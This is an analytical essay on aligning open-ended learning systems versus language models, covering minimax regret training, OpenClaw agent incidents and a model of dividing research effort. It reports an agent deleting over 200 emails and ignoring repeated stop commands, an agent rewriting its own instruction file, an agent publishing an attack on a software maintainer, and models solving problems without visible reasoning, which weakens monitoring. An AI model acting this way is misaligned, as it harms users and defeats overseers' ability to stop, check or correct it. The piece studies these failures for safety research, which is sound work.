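Minimax regret training looks for the strategy whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

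In a made-up example with two mazes, the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of training runs and somewhere else in 0.1%. A mouse that looks for cheese is slightly slower when the cheese is in the corner, because it checks other places on the way.

| Strategy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
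| Look for cheese | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.9 | | |

Training for average reward favors the mouse that goes to the corner, which averages 0.999, over the one that looks for cheese, which averages 0.995. Training for minimax regret instead favors the mouse that looks for cheese, because its worst shortfall is 0.005, compared with 0.9 for the other. This holds however rare the second maze is, as long as the training includes it.

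Maximizing the lowest reward in any maze gives no reason to prefer one mouse over the other if the cheese in some maze is walled off. Every strategy gets zero there, so both mice have the same lowest reward. Regret avoids this problem because nobody could have done better in that maze, so both mice have a regret of zero there.

The paper proves that an agent with almost the highest possible average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that comes close enough to minimizing its worst regret cannot, within the set of environments considered. In practice, a program can't check every environment, and it usually doesn't know the best possible result, which it would need to calculate regret exactly. Methods from open-ended learning estimate regret instead and keep training the agent in environments where the estimate is high, much as POET looks for obstacle courses of suitable difficulty.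 In three kinds of small grid world, agents trained on randomly generated levels learned the wrong goal. Agents trained on levels chosen by estimated regret did so less often, though the methods did not always find the best strategy.

This works only if the designer's reward is right and the training can produce situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. It would not help in Han and colleagues' collusion game, where the reward itself favored bad behavior. Their mathematics test is more promising, because skipping the code was right on the common easy problems but wrong on the hard ones. A program that chose practice problems by regret would keep giving the agent hard problems until the agent used code for them.

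### The missing experiment

The short experiments are most useful as warnings and as a way to find out how alignment fails. Measuring transfer requires comparing an aligned copy of a model with an unaligned copy while both keep learning. Han and colleagues' tests allow a rough version of this comparison. Before the easy problems, the model trained with DPO used code 14 percentage points more than the untrained model, and in round five the difference was 4 points. The model trained with GRPO went from 12 points above the untrained model to 8 points below it. In the bargaining test, the benefit of DPO lasted. These results vary too much to support a general estimate of how much alignment work transfers, even between language-model agents. None of the experiments involves brain-like AGI, so they provide even less evidence about transfer to a different learning algorithm.

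Nobody seems to have published a long test that starts with a highly capable model and the best available alignment training. Researchers could let several copies of such a model learn for months, some from tasks that people chose and some from tasks they chose themselves, while one copy stayed fixed. Another group without the alignment training would show how much of the training's benefit remained. Some tasks should reward breaking a rule, a condition that Kutasov and colleagues' test left out. Each group would need several copies because a single event, such as one well-rated refund, might change how an agent develops.

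Researchers should keep the safety tests out of the learning process. They should test the copies with and without their saved notes, to tell the effects of changed notes from the effects of changed weights. They should also examine the models' internals, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

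Only a few companies could run this experiment with the most capable models, but other researchers could start with an open model and harmless tasks. Even a few weeks of continuous learning would go well beyond the 200 training steps and 100 rounds of conversation in Shao and colleagues' longest runs.

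## What deployed agents show about the line between the two kinds of system

Since early 2026, people have been running a rough, uncontrolled version of the missing long-term experiment on their own computers, and AI companies have been using similar agents for research. These agents keep memories, and some rewrite their own instructions. Alignment research on language models therefore now covers open-ended learners in part, because the agents it studies share some of their problems. It deals much less with systems that choose their own aims or keep producing new things, mainly because few deployed systems do either.

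### How an OpenClaw agent changes itself

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, for example by managing email. OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of several plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software puts these files into the model's prompt when it runs, and that the agent can read, edit and extend any of them. The agent runs about every 30 minutes even if nobody has written to it. According to UNU's *The lobster in the machine*, it can search a public registry called ClawHub for new skills.

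One of the files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and limits. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change. The agent can therefore edit this file by design, including the request to report changes.

The results can be good. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes reading the agent's notes about them and finding a rule for making decisions that they had never told the agent but thought fit them well.

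### The deleted emails

Sheth and colleagues cite two OpenClaw cases as early signs of the trouble they expect from open-ended systems. One happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their source for it is a newspaper, the San Francisco Standard, but Yue also described the incident on X, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Yue asked her agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. By her account, her instruction disappeared in the process, and the agent started deleting. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports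 that it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Compaction would explain why the agent started without permission. It doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it three times in three minutes to stop, since those messages were new. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model while it was busy, but her posts don't show whether this happened.

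Sheth and colleagues use the case to illustrate how unpredictable open-ended systems are, but it is a poor example because a person had set the task and the agent lost information instead of learning anything. The agent was more like a fixed model given a much larger input than its testers tried. The case is still relevant to any agent that runs long enough to condense its own history, since condensing can erase a rule that exists only in memory. A safer design would have the email program block deletions until the user approved them, regardless of what the model remembered.

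### The edited instruction file

The other case would be a much better example of a system changing itself. According to Sheth and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioral instructions to its own SOUL.md, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Their only source is a page of safety advice from CrewClaw, a vendor of ready-made configuration files for agents (Product Hunt, *CrewClaw*). The agent's owner does not seem to have published an account. The story is plausible, because OpenClaw allows every step in it, but outsiders can't check whether it happened or what the new instructions were.

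A similar case is much better documented. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. The maintainer who writes The Shamblog rejected the code, and a 1,100-word attack on the maintainer then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and shared its SOUL.md file, which included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Neither is in OpenClaw's template, and the operator did not know when either passage had been added or changed.

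The blog's author gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. If the agent acted without direction, the operator may have written it a combative file, or the agent may have edited the file until it became combative. The author suspects a mixture, since some lines contain human-looking mistakes and others read like AI writing. If the operator wrote the important lines, a model followed a bad prompt, but if the agent wrote them, its values drifted in use, which is what Sheth and colleagues warn about. A reliable history of the file would settle the question, and plain text makes one easy to keep. Bau Lab already has a dashboard of edits for its agents.

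The operator had also switched the agent between several companies' models, so the agent's text persisted while its weights were replaced. A company can therefore post-train its model carefully and still have no influence over a file that another company's model wrote and its own model must now follow.

### Why these cases give no rates

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many agents could have failed, how long each one ran, and what share of failures became public.

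OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, according to Sheth and colleagues. Suppose each user runs one agent. If one agent in 1,000 drifts badly each month and 1% of those cases become public, there will be three public reports a month. There will also be three if only one agent in 10,000 drifts badly but 10% of cases become public. Failure rates that differ by a factor of ten can therefore produce the same number of reports.

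Even the number of agents is hard to establish. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of such agents, notes that 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in its first weeks. But The Shamblog cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there.

It isn't clear whether the published cases make deployed agents look better or worse than they are. Dramatic failures get more attention than agents that quietly improve their notes, but owners may never notice slow drift. *Agents of Chaos* concedes that there is little evidence about which failures occur when agents run continuously and can modify themselves. The controlled studies of drift can measure how often it occurs, but they cover much shorter periods.

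Companies that log their agents' work could publish rates of misbehavior. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. To calculate a rate from these cases, outsiders would need to know how many comparable tasks the agents performed and how reliably OpenAI detects misbehavior.

### Agents that do AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three quarters of the combined time. Before June, agents had worked fewer total days than the human staff.

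The figure measures how long agents run, in eight-hour workdays, not how much they accomplish. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as more than three days of research "output", which overstates what OpenAI measured.

People still appear to set the direction, based on OpenAI's other figures. Staff set the priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of the text that agents produce is high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls this system an automated research intern and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

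In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This percentage can't be compared with OpenAI's runtime figure, but both describe work that starts with a person's request.

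### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI's chief scientist published a more worried essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. Pachocki (2026) calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more capable, they work in situations less like those in their training, and they may not carry over the values they learned there.

He sees a weakness in both main approaches. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They can also encourage the model to draw on examples of good character in its pretraining data. That may not survive further training, because a model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever works.

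Pachocki warns that progress in alignment that generalizes "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence, which implies that alignment has to stay ahead, not just keep pace. He reports progress, for example that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

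OpenAI mainly checks whether alignment generalizes by monitoring a model's written reasoning, and Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. The method depends on developers not supervising the reasoning during training, so the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning out.

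Open-endedness researchers make a similar argument but give a different cause for the new situations a system meets. Pachocki's models meet them because people give the models harder work in a changing world, whereas a fully open-ended system would create them itself. A training method that reliably solved Pachocki's problem would probably help with open-ended systems too, though it might not be enough.

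### How far along the range these systems are

The range from fixed to open-ended systems combines several features, and deployed systems have not moved equally far on all of them.

| System | Who sets the goals | What changes | Does novelty continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with fixed weights and no memory | Its users | Only the current conversation | No |
| OpenClaw agent | Mostly its user, though it can schedule tasks for itself | Notes, instructions and tools | Nobody has shown that it does |
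| OpenAI's research process | Mostly people | Code, experiments and successive models | Possibly, while people can still learn from the results |
| Fully open-ended system | Often the system itself | Potentially everything | Yes, by definition |

OpenClaw agents have moved furthest toward open-endedness in what they can change, and less far in setting their own goals. The operator of one agent, MJ Rathbun, let it find projects, manage its own reminders and decide how to respond to people, but set its overall aim of fixing bugs in scientific software. Editing a file does not by itself make an agent open-ended, since an agent that takes notes on one person's habits will probably run out of surprising things to write.

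OpenAI's research process is more likely to keep producing novelty, but it involves a whole company. A safety test of one agent with a narrow assignment would not show where the company's research was heading.

### Reaching the problem, or meeting it late

These developments support the favorable view that mainstream alignment research is reaching the problems of open-ended learning through its own systems. Pachocki puts generalization to unfamiliar situations at the center of alignment. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, a step toward the continuous testing that Sheth and colleagues want. Researchers can also study memory and self-editing in existing agents instead of guessing what future systems will look like. In 2016, Christiano made much the same case for working on prosaic AI.

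The less favorable reading is that the field is dealing with these problems late and one incident at a time. Leike and colleagues included self-modification in their gridworlds in 2017, and Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent's memory could weaken its refusals. OpenClaw still spread to a very large number of users with important safety rules in text that an agent could lose or rewrite. Alignment researchers at the big companies did not design OpenClaw, but people ran it on those companies' models, so the failure is only partly theirs. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, but only after a serious incident involving its own agents.

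Both readings fit what happened at OpenAI, where the response was substantial but came after the damage. The favorable reading is becoming more accurate for agents with memory and editable instructions, because companies now have strong practical reasons to study them. Learning from incidents works reasonably well when a failure is obvious and limited, as Yue's was, but badly when an agent changes slowly and nobody compares its files with last month's. It also can't prepare anyone for features that deployed systems don't yet have. None of the OpenClaw cases involved an agent that updated its own weights or chose its overall purpose, so fixing what went wrong in them would leave those abilities untested.

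## A simple model of how to divide research effort

How much alignment effort to devote to open-ended learners before they are in wide use depends mainly on how likely they are to become transformative first, and on how much of the work on language models would still help if they did. A short calculation can combine these two quantities, though only as an illustration, since nobody knows either well. It suggests that unless open-ended learners are very likely to come first, the field's present focus on language models does almost no harm if even a modest share of that work would carry over, but that the focus is harmful if none would.

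### Effort in proportion to probability

Let $p$ be the chance that an open-ended learner unlike today's language models becomes transformative first. Let $x$ be the share of alignment effort devoted to such learners, so that $1-x$ goes to language models. Assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the effort on a problem helps by the same amount. The best division then maximizes

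$$p\ln(x) + (1-p)\ln(1-x).$$

At the best division, moving one more researcher in either direction gains nothing, so the two slopes are equal:

$$\frac{p}{x}=\frac{1-p}{1-x}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad x=p.$$

If there is a 20% chance that such a learner comes first, it should get 20% of the effort.

In the closest precedent, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives later. He argued that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain by several factors of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

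In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt extends this to whole fields. Suppose a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. They solve 16 with 200 units of effort and 58 with 1,000. At 1,000 units, each extra unit achieves about a quarter of what it did at 200; if returns were exactly logarithmic, it would achieve a fifth. He warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail early in a field's development, and research on the safety of open-ended learners is still at that stage.

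Funders reason in a similar way. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tries to equalize marginal returns, so that the last dollar does as much good in one area as in another, which is the same condition that gave $x=p$. When cost-effectiveness is too hard to estimate directly, the organization uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies.

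*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues, however, that neglectedness is a weak guide when the other people involved share your values, are well informed and are fairly rational, because they probably have good reasons for leaving the area alone. This concern applies less here because jobs and products drew many people to language models whether or not they had compared the options.

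### Adding transfer

Now suppose that a fraction $\tau$ of the work on language models is also useful for open-ended learners. Effective effort on those learners becomes $x+\tau(1-x)$, and the best division maximizes

$$p\ln\big(x+\tau(1-x)\big)+(1-p)\ln(1-x).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p(1-\tau)}{\tau+(1-\tau)x}=\frac{1-p}{1-x}, \quad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is at least $p$, the best share is zero. When the best share is positive, effective effort on open-ended learners is still exactly $p$, but part of it comes from language-model research.

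The present share is roughly 1–5% by Arb Research's headcounts, or up to 16% if RL safety is included. The next table assumes a present share of 3% and $p=0.2$. Under logarithmic returns, dividing effort badly does as much harm as losing some percentage of the field's total effort, and the last column gives that percentage.

| Transfer ($\tau$) | Best share | Value of one more researcher on open-ended learners, relative to one more on language models | Cost of staying at 3%, as a loss of total effort |
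|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8 times | 20% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.6 times | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.9 times | 0.2% |

If none of the work on language models carries over to open-ended learners, the present division of effort is as bad as losing a fifth of all alignment researchers. Most of that loss disappears if even a tenth of the work carries over.

When $\tau$ is uncertain, it is better to choose the share that does best on average across its possible values, because putting the average $\tau$ into the formula can give too small a share. Suppose $\tau$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The formula gives a share of zero for the average, 0.2, but the share that does best on average is about 13%. Having no one work on open-ended learners would be disastrous if nothing carried over, while a 13% share would be only somewhat wasteful if a lot did. Part of this result comes from the logarithm, which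 makes zero effort infinitely bad, but even if the two possible values are 0.05 and 0.35, the best share is still about 9%. This kind of uncertainty is realistic because experiments so far have produced very different results on how well alignment lasts.

Work on open-ended learners can also help with language models, for example by providing methods for finding prompts that make them misbehave. If a tenth of the work on each kind of system helps with the other, the best share of effort for open-ended learners at $p=0.2$ rises from 11% to 13%.

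### What each side would have to believe

The numbers below are guesses at what each view implies, not estimates that its supporters have published.

| View | $p$ | $\tau$ | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models come first, and methods carry over well | 5% | 0.3 | 0% |
| Language models come first, but methods are specific to them | 10% | 0.02 | 8% |
| A new learning algorithm comes first, as Byrnes expects | 90% | 0.05 | 89% |
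| Self-evolving language-model agents also count as open-ended, and little carries over to them | 60% | 0.1 | 56% |
| The same, but half carries over | 60% | 0.5 | 20% |

Someone with the third view would consider a 3% share as bad as losing about 86% of the field's effort, so Byrnes's alarm is easy to understand. He disagrees with the field mainly about $p$, and the past year's progress in language models is evidence against his view.

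The last two rows use a broader definition, under which an agent can be both a language model and an open-ended learner. Sheth and colleagues' warning would matter if present methods failed on systems that keep changing, even without a new learning algorithm. Their disagreement with Christiano's argument that known and future systems share techniques is therefore mostly about $\tau$. The present share would also be higher under this definition, but nobody has counted it.

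### If returns aren't logarithmic

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but has used a different curve for the charities that GiveWell recommends. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to total spending raised to the power $\eta=0.375$. Logarithmic returns correspond to $\eta=1$. With no transfer, the best division becomes

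$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

For $p=0.2$ and $\eta=0.375$, this gives a share of only 2.4%, close to the present share. When returns diminish slowly, it is better to concentrate effort on the more likely case. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt writes that he still leans toward his own model for the difficulty of finding research breakthroughs, but that the slower curve may suit funding opportunities, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for.

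Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In a parable by Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography is likelier to work than guessing and building models, so every chemist uses X-rays, and they are still working on it. Kitcher supposes that $n$ people give method $i$ a chance $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$ of success, where $p_i$ is the most the method could achieve and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to effort. With $N$ people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

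$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

If the better method is four times as promising, about 27% of the chemists should work on the worse one when $kN=3$, and none should when $kN=1$. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If safety research on open-ended learners works this way, a handful of isolated researchers may be the worst arrangement, since they are taken from other work and are too few to get far.

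Cotton-Barratt's parable also explains why a community can agree on $p$ and still put too little effort into open-ended learners. Each researcher who thinks $p$ is 20% has a good reason to choose language models, but if everyone does so, nobody works on open-ended learners. He adds that people hate to look silly, and that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably seem wasted afterward.

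### Research on systems that don't exist yet

Many people would object that research on future systems is less productive. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this problem nearsightedness. Writing in 2014, when most experts expected human-level AI to be decades away, he thought that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it then instead of later. Early research could address the wrong risk, someone else might do it anyway, or later tools might make it easy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise warns that early work may produce safeguards that prove infeasible or unnecessary.

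Lower productivity alone doesn't change the best share. If each hour on open-ended learners achieves only a fraction $a$ of what it would for a familiar system, then $\ln(ax)=\ln a+\ln x$, and $\ln a$ doesn't depend on $x$. Each hour accomplishes less, but each bit of progress is worth more because there has been less of it, and the two effects cancel.

They stop canceling once there is transfer, because language-model research then supplies some of the same help more efficiently. The best share becomes

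$$x=p-\frac{(1-p)\,\tau}{a-\tau},$$

or zero if $\tau$ is at least $pa$. With $p=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, halving the productivity of early work cuts the best share from 11% to zero. The objection is therefore strong if some language-model work carries over, and weak if none does.

It is also strong if people with better information will do most of the work later. Cotton-Barratt's formula allows for this. For two problems $S$ and $L$, it gives the relative value of a little extra work as

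$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)},$$

where $p$ is the chance of facing the problem, $n$ is how relevant work done now will be, and $r$ is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. In his case $S$ was AI that comes soon and $L$ was AI that comes later. Colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable even though early AI was much less likely. When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work tomorrow, later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates also varied enough that one person's numbers could reverse another's conclusion.

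Suppose that $p=0.2$ for open-ended learners and that language models will get 20 times as much work in total. An extra researcher is then more valuable on open-ended learners if early work on them is at least a fifth as relevant as work on language models. With Ord's figure of one tenth, the extra researcher is more valuable on language models.

Byrnes gives a partial answer in *Foom & Doom 1*: if the next kind of AI resembles the brain, researchers can study brains now. Self-evolving agents already exist, so nearsightedness is a poor reason to ignore them. It is a much better reason to go slowly with research on an AI-generating algorithm that might invent a kind of network nobody has seen. Ord also makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or draws other people in, and he thinks flexible resources such as money and influence keep their value better than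 specific results.

A deeper version of the objection is that one problem may simply be harder to make progress on, however familiar it is. If a doubling of effort helps $c$ times as much for open-ended learners as for language models, then without transfer

$$x=\frac{pc}{pc+1-p}.$$

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggests how widely $c$ might vary. If $c$ ranges from 0.1 to 10, the best share at $p=0.2$ ranges from 2% to 71%. Nobody has estimated $c$ for this case, so uncertainty about it could matter more than the fairly narrow disputes about $p$.

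### Could the research hasten what it prepares for?

The dispute over RLHF was partly about whether safety research makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work does. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that some of this research may work only if AI gains new abilities. For instance, an AI that learns human preferences from examples might need a very good model of human psychology.

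Here research can also change $p$, the chance that an open-ended learner comes first. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% if an open-ended learner comes first and 20% if a language model does. If $p$ is 20%, the total risk is 28%. A research program that lowers the 60% to 54% reduces the total by 1.2 percentage points. But if the program also raises $p$ to about 23.5%, the total risk returns to 28%.

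A larger budget for the safety of open-ended learners might partly pay for building them. Byrnes complains that people trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describe their work in words that sound like safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". But the risk depends on the topic. Working out how the cortex learns helps people build brain-like AGI much more than working out which rewards would make such an AGI honest. Testing whether existing agents stay aligned should do little to help anyone build a new kind of learner.

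The same reasoning can justify the opposite policy. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that if language models are unusually easy to align, making them more capable so that they come first could reduce the total risk. The post concedes that its numbers are arbitrary and that many people are already trying to make language models more capable, so one more person might change little. The argument also requires much more confidence in the relative safety of language models than the evidence supports.

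### How much warning is enough?

The calculation so far treats the division of effort as permanent, but researchers can switch to other work later. Google DeepMind's plan depends on their being able to switch. The plan assumes that large jumps in AI's capabilities are rare, so new risks should not come as a surprise. But it also supports some longer-term bets, such as applying formal methods to AI.

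Suppose the field works for $D$ years before it becomes clear which kind of system is coming, and everyone then spends the remaining $w$ years on that kind. With no transfer, the best division maximizes

$$p\ln(xD+w)+(1-p)\ln\big((1-x)D+w\big),$$

which gives, for $p$ below one half,

$$x=p-\frac{w}{D}(1-2p),$$

or zero if this is negative. For $p=0.2$ and $D=5$ years:

| Warning time | Best share before the warning |
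|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 6 months | 14% |
| 1 year | 8% |
| 20 months or more | 0% |

Byrnes expects between zero and two years of warning, which covers the whole table. Scott Alexander's guess of a few months, plus training time, implies a share of around 14%. Byrnes thinks a company in the lead could extend the warning by months at most. He also thinks tests during that period would be hard to interpret, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something when tested and work it out later.

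The table optimistically assumes that everyone can switch at once and be fully productive. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists between methods and stresses the need for well-planned training. Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people late doesn't make up for a late start. Ord calls this serial depth and is unsure how much it matters. Business examples suggested to him that the sequential work takes a couple of years at most, but there may be no more warning than that.

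If AI tripled the pace of safety research during a short warning period, researchers could do 20 months of work in about 7. That would be a strong argument for putting most effort into language models now, since researchers would rely on them for the work and need to trust them. But if finishing the new system is much easier than aligning it, as Byrnes expects, AI would also speed up work on that system and shorten the warning period.

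Flexibility therefore justifies a share smaller than $p$, but rarely zero. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, analyzes how to divide a fixed amount of effort among approaches to a problem of unknown difficulty. A failure might mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the best strategy is to keep making room for new approaches rather than settle on one permanently. Evidence about an approach comes from trying it, so a field that waits for evidence before moving anyone still has to fund someone to try the approach.

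A small group can also keep an unpopular idea alive until it is needed. Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.
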